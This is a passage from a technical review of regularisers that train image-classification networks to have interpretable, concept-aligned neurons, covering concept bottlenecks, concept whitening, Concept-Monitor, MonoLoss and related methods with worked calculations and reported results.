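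The slope of each penalty with respect to z is a − c. This is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the dog neuron and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for the cat neuron. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the dog neuron's z and lowers the cat neuron's. At an activation of 0.2, the dog neuron's z is −1.39. If training could move z directly, with a step size of 1 and λ = 0.1, one step would raise z by 0.08 and the activation from 0.20 to 0.21. With λ = 1, the same step would raise the activation to 0.36. In practice, training changes the neuron's incoming weights, each in proportion to the activation arriving through it, so the connections from lower neurons that were active on this dog grow the most.

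The task loss also acts on neuron 17, and it may oppose the concept penalty. Suppose the network would classify slightly better if the neuron fired less on dogs, so the task loss pulls z down with a constant strength of 0.05. The concept penalty pulls z up with strength λ(1 − a). With λ = 0.1 the two pulls balance at an activation of 0.5, and with λ = 1 they balance at 0.95. With λ = 0.01 the upward pull never exceeds 0.01, so the neuron's activation on dogs falls towards zero despite its label.

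This loss doesn't stop other neurons in the layer from representing dogs too, so ablating neuron 17 might change little. It also can't penalise neuron 17 for firing on something that never appears in the labelled images.

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) tried almost the same loss as a comparison for their own method. They assigned seven object concepts to seven axes of a layer in ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, and found that the loss did not by itself separate the concepts. But their test compared the whole layer's activations for images of different concepts. A network with a perfect dog neuron could still fail this test, because hundreds of other neurons respond to dogs and cats alike.

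### Concept-Monitor: a neuron near every word

Labelling images for every concept is expensive. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) avoids this by using CLIP, a model that scores how well a word fits a picture, to compare neurons with concepts during training. The training penalty is low when every word on a list has at least one neuron close to it, so the researchers don't have to decide which neuron gets which concept.

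The calculation starts with a similarity between each neuron and each word. IoU has no useful gradient, so Khan and colleagues use a smooth measure called cos cubed, from Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. It takes a neuron's activations on a batch of pictures and CLIP's ratings of the word on the same pictures, and rescales both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then cubes every entry and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

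$$\text{sim} = \frac{\bar{q}^3\cdot\bar{p}^3}{\lVert\bar{q}^3\rVert\,\lVert\bar{p}^3\rVert}$$

q̄ holds the rescaled activations and p̄ the rescaled ratings. Cubing makes the strongest responses dominate, because a picture two standard deviations above the mean counts as 8, while a picture half a standard deviation above it counts as 0.125.

The next step places each neuron in the same space as the words. CLIP turns every word into a vector, and the neuron's embedding is a weighted average of these vectors:

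$$u_n = \sum_i w_i^n f(\text{word}_i), \qquad w_i^n = \frac{e^{\text{sim}_i^n/T}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}_j^n/T}}$$

where f is CLIP's text encoder and T, the temperature, is 0.01. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog", 0.28 with "cat" and 0.20 with "tree", and the list has no other words. Its weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and almost nothing, so its embedding lies most of the way towards "dog". This low temperature means that a neuron which matches dogs and cats nearly equally can still pass for mostly a dog neuron. A high one is no use either. With T = 0.5, Khan and colleagues found that the embeddings barely changed during training, because every word counted about the same.

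The penalty itself is the anchor distance. For each word on the list, which the paper calls an anchor, one finds the nearest neuron, and then averages these distances over all the words:

$$d_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\min_j \lVert u_j - f(a_i)\rVert$$

If the nearest neurons to "dog", "cat" and "tree" are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the anchor distance is 0.4. Training then reduces

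$$L = L_{\text{std}} + \beta\, d_{\text{anchor}}$$

where L_std is the ordinary task loss and β has the role of λ. Because only the nearest neuron to each word enters the sum, the penalty gives no push at all to a neuron that isn't the nearest to any.

Khan and colleagues got the idea from watching networks train. A ResNet-18 trained normally had a final anchor distance of 0.38, while one trained with too high a learning rate reached 3% accuracy and an anchor distance of 0.47. The difference is a reason to try the penalty, but it could simply mean that a network that fails to learn its task also learns few concepts.

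They tested on a subset of Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, with 1,000 training images per kind. They trained the network for 40 passes over the data and applied the penalty to the last block of layers before the output, with β = 1. The anchors were the concept labels from Broden. Running the Broden images through the network at every step would have taken too long, so they measured the neurons on each batch of training images instead.

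| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable neurons | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.48% | 106 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, with penalty | 48.33% | 148 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.12% | 544 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, with penalty | 49.32% | 361 | 0.27 |

A neuron counts as interpretable here if its similarity to its best-matching word exceeds a threshold. The count used Broden's images, which neither network had trained on, so the rise in ResNet-18 wasn't caused by overfitting to the batches.

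For ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 0.85 points, far more than the variation between runs, and the number of interpretable neurons rose by 39%. For ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 0.20 points, which is less than the standard network's variation of 0.44 points, and the number of interpretable neurons fell by a third.

The falling count undermines the claim that this regulariser makes networks both more accurate and easier to read. In ResNet-50 the penalty reduced the anchor distance as intended, but the network still ended up with fewer neurons that match a word well. So a low anchor distance doesn't guarantee readable neurons. One possible reason is that the penalty doesn't reward duplicates. Khan and colleagues counted 15 dog neurons and 10 cat neurons in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One dog neuron is enough to satisfy the penalty, so a network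 could lose others without increasing it. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the count rose in the smaller network.

Even the ResNet-18 gain calls for caution, because the penalty gives the network information that CLIP learned from other data, which the standard network never gets (see "Does it improve accuracy more than ordinary regularisers do?").

### Making the answer pass through the concepts

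A stricter approach makes the final answer depend only on the labelled neurons. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer of a network to have one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to predict its concept. The later layers receive only this layer's output. A bird classifier, for example, first predicts features such as whether the wings are black or the beak is curved, then predicts the species from those features.

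With g for the part of the network that turns an image x into concept predictions and f for the part that turns those into an answer, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f(g(x)),\,y) + \lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}(g_j(x),\,c_j)$$

where y is the right answer and c_j the label for concept j. Koh and colleagues call this joint training. They also tried training the lower part on concepts alone and then fitting the upper part to its predictions (sequential training), or fitting the upper part to the true concept labels (independent training). As λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential version.

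Labelling the concepts is the main expense. One test used 36,369 knee X-rays, on which radiologists had graded ten signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs and narrow joint spaces. The other used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label, even in a photograph where its wings are hidden.

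The bottleneck improved predictions on the X-rays, where the network estimated severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The root-mean-square error was 0.441 for the standard network and 0.418 with joint or sequential training. Accuracy fell on the birds, from 82.5% to 80.1% with joint training and to about 76% with the other two methods. A loss of two to seven points is noticeable for a user who cares about species, though Koh and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable overall.

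They offer some theory for when a bottleneck should help. Suppose everything is linear, the answer depends on the input only through k concepts, and the input has d dimensions. With a great deal of training data, the bottleneck's excess error, relative to the standard model's, is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

where r is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and r = 0.1, this limit is 0.1, so the bottleneck removes at least 90% of the excess error. If r rises to 10, the limit is 0.91 and the concepts may hardly help. Real networks aren't linear, but the X-ray task resembles the favourable case. Radiologists use those ten signs to assign the grade in the first place. A sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as a standard network trained on all of them.

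Koh and colleagues also trained a baseline without a bottleneck. They kept the standard network, let it use its whole last layer for the answer, and added a loss that rewarded this layer for predicting the concepts. Bird accuracy rose to 83.8%, against 82.7% for the same kind of network without the extra loss, and the X-ray error fell from 0.443 to 0.425. The gain in accuracy was larger than the spread between runs. The extra loss did not give any concept its own neuron, though, because a mixture of many neurons in the last layer could represent a concept and still satisfy the loss. So the bird labels helped, and forcing the answer through single concept neurons removed some of the benefit.

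Bottlenecks made fewer errors than a standard network when the background stopped predicting the species. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using a different kind of place for each species during training. They shuffled the places at test time. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The background is a poor clue to a concept such as "black wings", because the concept occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues warn that the advantage might not hold for a different set of concepts or a different change in the data.

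Direct training also produced more accurate concept predictions than searching for the concepts afterwards. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the bird attributes in a standard network's activations, and these classifiers got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. This is evidence against relying on post hoc methods alone, at least when concept labels are already available.

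A person can also change the model's answer by correcting a concept neuron. On the X-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on λ. With λ = 0.01 on the same task, replacing the predictions with true values made the answers slightly worse, so the neurons must have carried information other than the grades they were named after, which is called leakage. Leakage may account for much of the accuracy on birds, since Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, reached only about 37% when predicting species from people's labels of each photograph (see "Does a labelled neuron mean what its label says?").

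### Bottlenecks without concept labels

The label-free version by Oikarinen and colleagues replaces the human labels with two models, GPT-3 and CLIP. They asked GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP could hardly find in the training pictures, and anything too close to a class name. They applied the last filter because a "dog" neuron would explain nothing about why the network classified a picture as a dog.

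A fixed, existing network supplies the activations. The method learns a new layer on top, with one neuron per concept, by maximising the cos cubed similarity between each neuron and its phrase. It drops any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images. A final layer then connects each class to only 25 to 35 concepts, so that a person can read the reasons for a decision. The process took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor and produced 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 4,505 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

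On ImageNet the label-free bottleneck got 71.95% right, compared with 76.13% for the standard network. The standard network was more accurate on all five datasets tested, by 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points. Oikarinen and colleagues prefer to compare the bottleneck with a standard network whose final layer has equally few connections. Against that network, the bottleneck was more accurate on three datasets and less accurate on two. This is the right comparison for someone who wants a short list of reasons for each decision, but someone who only wants accurate answers would use the ordinary standard network.

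The method leaves the original network unchanged, so it doesn't regularise that network. The network's hidden neurons remain as polysemantic as before, and only the neurons in the new layer have names.

### Turning the axes towards the concepts

Some concepts may already have their own directions in a layer, but not ones that line up with neurons. Chen and colleagues designed concept whitening for this situation. It replaces a normalisation layer, which many image networks already contain, with a step that whitens the activations and then rotates them.

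Whitening shifts and rescales the activations so that every axis has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so the designer can choose which rotation to apply. Concept whitening uses the one that makes images of the first concept activate axis 1 as strongly as possible, images of the second activate axis 2, and so on.

If a layer has two axes and, after whitening, the average dog image sits at (0.6, 0.8) and the average cat image at (−0.8, 0.6), the two directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can send dogs to (1, 0) and cats to (0, 1). If cats sit at (0.8, 0.6) instead, no rotation can put each concept on its own axis. The best rotation gives the average dog image 0.8 on the dog axis and 0.6 on the cat axis. To do better, the network would have to learn different features below this layer. Concept whitening doesn't train it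 to do that, because it trains the network's weights on the task alone and, every 20 batches, uses concept images to adjust only the rotation.

The concept images can come from a separate collection. Chen and colleagues used COCO, a set of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around 80 kinds of object, and cropped the pictures to the boxes. They inserted the new layer into four networks that others had trained on Places365, then trained each for one more pass over the data. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +0.2 points. Each run used three randomly chosen concepts, in layers with up to hundreds of axes. Chen and colleagues report, however, that accuracy changed little with the number of concepts.

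In a separate test, Chen and colleagues measured how well the layer separated seven concepts. They divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in a standard ResNet-18, meaning that images of different concepts were almost as similar as images of the same concept. With concept whitening, it was 0.35.

The small loss in performance makes sense, because a rotation discards no information. But the method can't do much about superposition, where a layer represents more concepts than it has axes, since rotating the axes doesn't add any.

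How well an axis matches its name also depends on the depth of the layer. In the second layer of ResNet-18, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis mostly had a white or grey object on a blue background. The top images all showed aeroplanes only in much later layers. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to watch a concept develop. An engineer who used the early axis to detect aeroplanes would get many false alarms.

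Concept whitening leaves most axes unnamed, and the network can use these for anything. *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by grouping axes under broad concepts such as "beak" or "nape" (the back of a bird's neck). Some axes in a group get a specific label, such as "red nape", and the rest are free. An image with only the broad label counts towards whichever axis in the group responds to it most.

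In one trial, Barton and colleagues labelled black, green, red and white napes but gave blue napes only the broad label "nape colour". The free axis picked out birds with a shared colouring that none of the labelled axes covered, which the researchers identify as blue napes. The "green nape" axis was less successful, as some of its top pictures showed birds in front of green leaves.

Purity is how often an image with a concept scores higher on that concept's axis than an image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CUB with 36 specific concepts, purity was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the original concept whitening in the same layer and 0.77 for a concept bottleneck. On the COCO objects, the advantage over the original method largely vanished in the deeper layers, probably because food and animals are easier to separate than a bird's nape and throat. Most accuracy losses were below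 2% and all were below 5%, but they varied with the layer, so the designer has to try several layers and train a network for each.

### Steering towards clinical concepts

Concept penalties suit medical imaging because doctors have names for the features they look for, and networks often learn shortcuts instead of those features. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) presents a penalty called LCRReg that pulls a layer's activations towards the directions of chosen clinical concepts.

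Finding a concept's direction requires examples that differ only in that concept. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the researchers pasted patches containing microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that signal the disease's onset, into pictures of healthy retinas. For the matching negative examples, they pasted in healthy tissue. They passed 128 such pairs through the network and fitted a boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary. The main training images need no concept labels, but someone has to outline the microaneurysms in the source pictures.

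The penalty compares each activation vector with its projection onto the space that the concept vectors span:

$$L_{\text{LCR}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{a},\,\hat{\mathbf{a}})$$

where **a** is the activation vector and **â** the projection. With a single concept along the first axis, an activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0). The cosine is 0.6 and the penalty 0.4. An activation of (5, 0) has no penalty, and neither does (−5, 0). So the loss doesn't tell the network which eyes have microaneurysms. It only discourages activity in other directions. It doesn't give the concept a neuron either, because the concept vector can be any mixture of neurons.

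Corbetta and colleagues first tried the penalty on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. They trained ResNet-18 on 300 pictures in which every square had diagonal stripes, and tested it on 1,000 pictures without the stripes. The penalty improved accuracy on this task and on three harder versions of it.

The results on real eyes were modest. With the penalty, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes, fell from 96.8% to 94.7% on test images from the training collection. On five other collections, it rose from an average of 57.17% to 58.31%. Random guessing would score 50%, so both networks did little better than chance on unfamiliar data. A post hoc concept method scored 59.78% without the penalty and 61.18% with it.

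Corbetta and colleagues also added artificial markers that revealed the diagnosis in training, then swapped the markers in the test. Balanced accuracy rose from 15% to 31% for ResNet-18, but only from 15% to 17% for the much larger ResNet-152. For Inception-v3 it rose from 18% to 49%, but fell from 80% to 66% on the original pictures without markers. None of the improvements was statistically significant for any individual network.

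These trials also revealed a problem with the usual practice of choosing λ on validation data. If the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, a network that uses the shortcut scores best. Corbetta and colleagues found that settings chosen this way hardly helped, so they had to carry over a much stronger penalty from the experiments with shapes. A developer who doesn't already suspect a shortcut would have no reason to do that.

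### Fixing a few concepts in place

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) propose fixing the positions of a few concepts that matter to the people monitoring a network and letting training arrange the rest. They argue that if only a small share of a large model's concepts bears on safety, reserving positions for them shouldn't interfere with the others.

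They tested the idea on colours. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. It received the red, green and blue values of a colour and compressed them into four or five numbers, which it rescaled to a vector **z** of length 1. For examples with the label "red", the loss included

$$\Omega_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

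where **v** is the first axis. A red that scores 0.2 on this axis has a penalty of 0.8, and a red that scores 1 has none. A second term, for all colours, pushes apart any two that lie almost on top of each other. It raises their cosine similarity to the power of 100, so a similarity of 0.99 gives 0.37 and a similarity of 0.9 gives practically zero.

The label "red" appeared on only about 83 of 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%, and Fraser and Wielopolski assigned it with some randomness to imitate careless labelling. These few labels were enough to put red on its axis. When they subtracted the red component from the activations, the mean squared error for pure red rose from 0.00 to 0.28, while the error for colours such as lime, purple and grey stayed at 0.00. Replacing red with a neutral grey would have given an error of 0.25.

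Permanently deleting the axis was harder, because setting its weights to zero destroyed not only red but also the opposite colour, cyan, whose error rose by 0.34. The anchor term pulled red towards the positive end of the axis but didn't keep other colours away from the negative end. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by adding a term that pushes all colours off the red axis, while the anchor term still pulls labelled reds towards it. With this term and a fifth dimension, deleting the axis removed red and left cyan intact. The dog penalty in the hand-worked example handles the same problem with its (1 − c) part, which lowers neuron 17's activation on images without dogs, but only when those images are labelled.

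The published results come from the most selective of the best-performing networks among 60 training runs, and deletion was less reliable in the others. The test was also very easy. Colours have three dimensions and the network had four or five to store them in, so no concept had to share a dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski list language models the size of GPT-2 as a later step, and note that labels and similarities are much less clear-cut in language than in colours. Other researchers have already tried concept constraints in language models (see "Are there atomic concepts, and enough neurons for them?").

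The table compares each method with the same or a similar network trained without it.

| Method | What has labels | Layer constrained | Cost in labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Monitor penalty (Khan and colleagues) | Nothing new; CLIP matches neurons to words | Last block before the output | A list of words | +0.85 points (ResNet-18), +0.20 (ResNet-50) |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | Concepts in the training images | A concept layer that the answer must pass through | 10 grades per X-ray; 112 attributes per bird, by majority vote | X-ray error 0.441 to 0.418; birds −2.4 points |
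| Extra concept loss without a bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | The same | Last layer, as a whole | The same | X-ray error 0.443 to 0.425; birds +1.1 points |
| Label-free bottleneck (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Nothing by hand; GPT-3 lists concepts and CLIP rates them | A new layer on top of a fixed network | None | −2.4 to −5.0 points |
| Concept whitening (Chen and colleagues) | A separate set of concept images | One normalisation layer | Object boxes from COCO | −0.6 to +0.2 points |
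| Multi-granularity whitening (Barton and colleagues) | Concept images with broad or specific labels | One normalisation layer | Up to 38 specific concepts, with boxes or part locations | Most losses under 2%, all under 5% |
| LCRReg (Corbetta and colleagues) | A small set of synthetic concept images | One or more chosen layers | 128 image pairs, made from outlined lesions | −2.1 points on familiar data, +1.1 on other collections |
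| Sparse Concept Anchoring (Fraser and Wielopolski) | A few training examples | The compressed layer of an autoencoder | About 83 of 96,064 examples | No classification; reconstruction error 0.00 before any deletion |

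## Rewarding neurons for responding to one thing, without concept labels

Concept labels cost money, and to choose them in advance the designer must know which concepts the network will need. A purity regulariser avoids both problems because people name the neurons only after training. If neuron 17 ends up firing only on dogs' heads, an engineer can see this from the pictures that activate it.

The hard part is defining "a single meaning" in a loss without specifying what the meaning is. Some researchers use the shape of the neuron's activation map, some use the class labels that the network already trains on, and some use a second network to measure how similar the images that activate the neuron most are to each other.

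### One peak on one part of an animal

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each neuron in the top convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. They point out that a single neuron in an ordinary network may fire on both the head and the legs. They assume that a part appears in one place in the picture, and that a pattern repeated all over it is more likely to be a texture or a colour.

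For a map with n × n positions, they draw up n² templates. Each one describes what the map should look like if the part is at a particular position μ:

$$t_{ij} = \tau\cdot\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j]-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\,-1\right)$$

Here ‖·‖₁ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two positions, τ is a small positive constant, and β is 4. On an 8 × 8 map, the template's value is τ at the part itself, τ/2 one step away, zero at two steps, and −τ at four or more steps. One extra template, for pictures without the part, is −τ everywhere.

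A map's fit with a template is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the template's value at that position. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 in one position and at zero everywhere else. Its fit with the template for that position is 10τ. If the neuron also fires at 10 six steps away, the second peak contributes −10τ and the fit drops to zero. The templates include negative values because a second peak would not reduce the fit without them, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in a longer version of the paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*.

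The loss turns these fits into probabilities. The probability of map x given template T is e to the power of the fit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the training maps. The loss for one neuron is then minus the mutual information between maps and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Mutual information measures how much the neuron's map reveals about which template applies. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant, uncertainty about whether the part is present, and uncertainty about where it is. A map with one clear peak resolves both uncertainties. A map with equal peaks on the head and the legs leaves the position uncertain, so training pushes the neuron to stop responding to one of them.

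The formula doesn't involve classes, but the shortcut for computing its gradient does. The method assigns each neuron to the class whose pictures activate it most. For pictures of that class, it treats the template at the strongest activation as the right one, and for all other pictures it uses the empty template. So the method needs labels for which pictures show cats, but not for parts such as heads or legs.

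The network also masks each map, both in training and in use. It multiplies the map by the template for the map's strongest position and sets negative results to zero. On an 8 × 8 map, this leaves only the peak and its four neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues started from four image networks that others had trained on ImageNet: AlexNet and three versions of VGG. They trained these further on pictures of animals, with and without the new method. The single-category task was to tell one animal from everything else, and the multi-category task was to tell several animals apart.

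They measured part interpretability with a stricter version of the IoU test. For each neuron and each labelled part, they computed the share of pictures in which the neuron's strongest activations overlapped the part with an IoU above 0.2, then kept each neuron's highest share. The table gives results for six animals from Pascal VOC Part, a set of photographs with outlined body parts. Each cell shows the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second.

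| Network | Part interpretability, single-category | Accuracy, single-category | Part interpretability, multi-category | Accuracy, multi-category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.40 → 93.93% | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.82 → 94.17% | 0.502 → 0.734 | 81.93 → 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.74 → 95.47% | 0.435 → 0.601 | 78.15 → 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.66 → 95.39% | 0.723 → 0.897 | 89.71 → 91.60% |

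Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in every single-category comparison, including those on two other datasets. The largest drop was in VGG-16, whose error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. In the multi-category task, accuracy rose in every comparison, by as much as 8 points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that neurons that become interpretable early in training make the rest of the learning easier. This may be right, but they describe adding an extra convolutional layer only to the interpretable networks. Those networks therefore differ from the ordinary ones in the layer, the mask and the loss, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

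The interpretability scores have a similar problem, because Zhang and colleagues computed them after applying the mask. A mask that deletes everything far from the peak will make almost any neuron look more like a detector for one part. Their second measure is more convincing because it uses only the position of the peak, which the mask doesn't move. It measures how much the distance from the peak to a landmark, such as the animal's head, varies between pictures. In AlexNet on the same six animals, this variation fell from 0.140 to 0.088 of the picture's diagonal, so the neurons did learn to respond to the same spot more consistently.

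That spot was usually the head. The loss treats each neuron separately, so hundreds of them can respond to the same part. Some neurons also respond to things without a name. The longer paper mentions fragments of a part and the joint between two parts.

The method also rules out many ordinary concepts. It assumes that each picture contains one object and that two classes never share a part, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need different neurons. A neuron for fur would break two of the rules, because fur covers most of the animal and belongs to many species.

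### One class per neuron

If class labels account for much of the effect, one could drop the templates and tie neurons directly to classes. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) do this in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* with a Class-Specific Gate, which lets a neuron's activation through only when the picture belongs to the class, or one of the few classes, assigned to that neuron.

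Suppose the gate has assigned neuron 17 to dogs. When the network trains on a cat picture, the gate blocks neuron 17, so the rest of the network has to recognise the cat without it. Training therefore doesn't reward neuron 17 for responding to cats. The gate needs the right answer to do this, so it only works when the answer is known, as it is in training.

The network learns which neuron gets which class together with its weights, so nobody has to assign the classes by hand. A sparsity requirement limits each neuron to one class or a few. Liang and colleagues report that the resulting networks are also better at locating objects and at detecting adversarial pictures, which are altered to fool the network.

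Farvardin and Chapman (2026) argue in *End-to-end Feature Alignment* that learning the assignment makes it harder for training to reach a good solution. They instead fix the assignment from the start. The network's score for each class is the average of a block of neighbouring maps, so with three maps per class, the first three belong to class one, the next three to class two, and so on. This needs no extra loss term.

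Both approaches give the network neurons for "dog" and "cat" if those are the classes. They can't give it a neuron for something that many classes share, such as fur. (Penalising or rewarding class selectivity itself has produced the main evidence against the whole idea; see "The case against: good networks do not need one neuron per concept".)

### Groups of neurons that fire together

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) proposes a penalty that uses neither class labels nor concept labels. Before training, the method divides each layer's neurons into groups of equal size. Each group is meant to learn one concept, on the theory that several neurons together can capture it more robustly than one.

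The main term rewards neurons in the same group for firing in the same places. IoU would be the natural measure of this, but it has no useful gradient. Varshneya and colleagues therefore pass each map through a sigmoid, which gives every position a value ψ between 0 and 1, and define the distance between two neurons as

$$D(\psi_1,\psi_2)=\frac{2\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_1\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_2\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}$$

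If all the values were 0 or 1, this distance would equal one minus the IoU. For example, two neurons might have the four-position maps (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The maps differ by 0.7 in total and sum to 1.9 and 1.2, so the distance is (2 × 0.7)/(1.9 + 1.2 + 0.7), or about 0.37. Most of the distance comes from the second position, where only the first neuron fires strongly, and training will push the two values there together.

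A second term penalises activations far from the centre of a neuron's map. Like the templates, this favours one compact region.

The third term replaces weight decay. It adds up the sizes of the groups' weights without squaring them:

$$R_{\text{bn}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{g}\lVert w_{gl}\rVert$$

where w_gl holds all the weights of group g in layer l. As the L1 penalty does with single weights, this can shrink whole groups to nothing. Varshneya and colleagues hope to avoid having several groups for "car".

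The first experiment used artificial pictures, each with two coloured shapes. The 15 concepts to find were three shapes, three colours and their nine combinations. The network's only task was to detect whether a picture contained a square. With weight decay, the neurons in its second layer matched 10 of the 15 concepts, and with all three new terms they matched 14. But when the task was to identify the combination of shapes and colours, the network learned the concepts very well with any regulariser. The penalty may therefore be unnecessary when a task depends on many concepts.

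On real photographs, the baselines were published networks trained with weight decay. For AlexNet on Places365, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.14% to 50.46%, while the ratio of unique detectors rose from 0.176 to 0.244. This ratio is the number of different Broden concepts matched by at least one neuron in the last two convolutional layers, divided by the number of neurons in those layers. The two layers have 512 neurons, so the number of concepts rose from 90 to 125.

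Most of the improvement seems to come from the new weight penalty, not the grouping. Over all five layers, the concept count was 130 with weight decay, 173 with only the new weight penalty, and 185 with the two activation terms added. The new penalty alone added 43 of the 55 extra concepts, without any reward for neurons firing together. The baseline networks also came from other people's training runs, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

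AlexNet on Places365 is the most favourable case as well. VGG-16 kept its accuracy of 54.91% on the same data, and its ratio rose from 0.189 to 0.210. On ImageNet, VGG-16 lost 1.24 points of accuracy while the ratio went from 0.139 to 0.142, which is hardly worth having. (Varshneya and colleagues state that accuracy fell by less than 1% in each case, but their own figures for ImageNet show slightly more.)

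The number of unique detectors is an awkward test for this method. If every neuron in a group learned the same concept, as the loss is meant to encourage, the layer could have no more unique detectors than groups. The test also considers only each neuron's best-matching concept, so a higher count doesn't show that the neurons became purer.

### Similar pictures for each neuron

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, define purity by the pictures that a neuron fires on. If they are all alike, the neuron probably responds to one thing. The measure, called MonoScore, comes from earlier work on sparse autoencoders. It needs a separate image network, such as CLIP, that turns each picture into a vector of length 1, so that similar pictures get vectors with a high cosine similarity. With ã for the neuron's activation on a picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s for the similarity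 of two pictures, the score is

$$MS=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The score is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs where the neuron fires strongly on both. Suppose a neuron fires at 1 on two dogs and at 0.5 on a car. The dogs have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the car. The score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55. If the neuron stopped firing on the car, its score would rise to 0.9.

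The number of pairs made this too slow for training. A set of 65,536 pictures has over two billion of them, and computing the score took about 25 minutes. But the sum over pairs can be rewritten:

$$\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}=\tfrac12\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n\tilde a_n\mathbf h_n\Big\rVert^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2\right)$$

where **h**ₙ is the vector for picture n. Squaring the weighted sum of the vectors multiplies every picture with every other, which produces all the pairs at once. It counts each pair twice and also pairs each picture with itself, and the rest of the formula corrects for this. The same trick works for the denominator. One pass through the pictures is now enough, and the 25 minutes become 1.2 seconds with exactly the same result.

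MonoLoss is one minus the active neurons' average score on each batch of training pictures. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used it in two different ways.

In their main experiments, they trained sparse autoencoders on activations from three pretrained image networks, with and without MonoLoss, and left the networks themselves unchanged. For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, adding MonoLoss raised the average score from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variation the autoencoder reproduced fell only slightly, from 0.786 to 0.781.

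The quantity that training maximises is expected to rise, so class purity, which uses ImageNet's labels, is a better check. Class purity is the share of the pictures activating a unit that belong to the unit's most common class. It rose in all 12 combinations of network and autoencoder. In the best case it went from 0.152 to 0.723, but in some cases it rose by less than 0.01. As a side effect, the strongest penalty in one series of runs left nearly 40% of the units with a score of zero.

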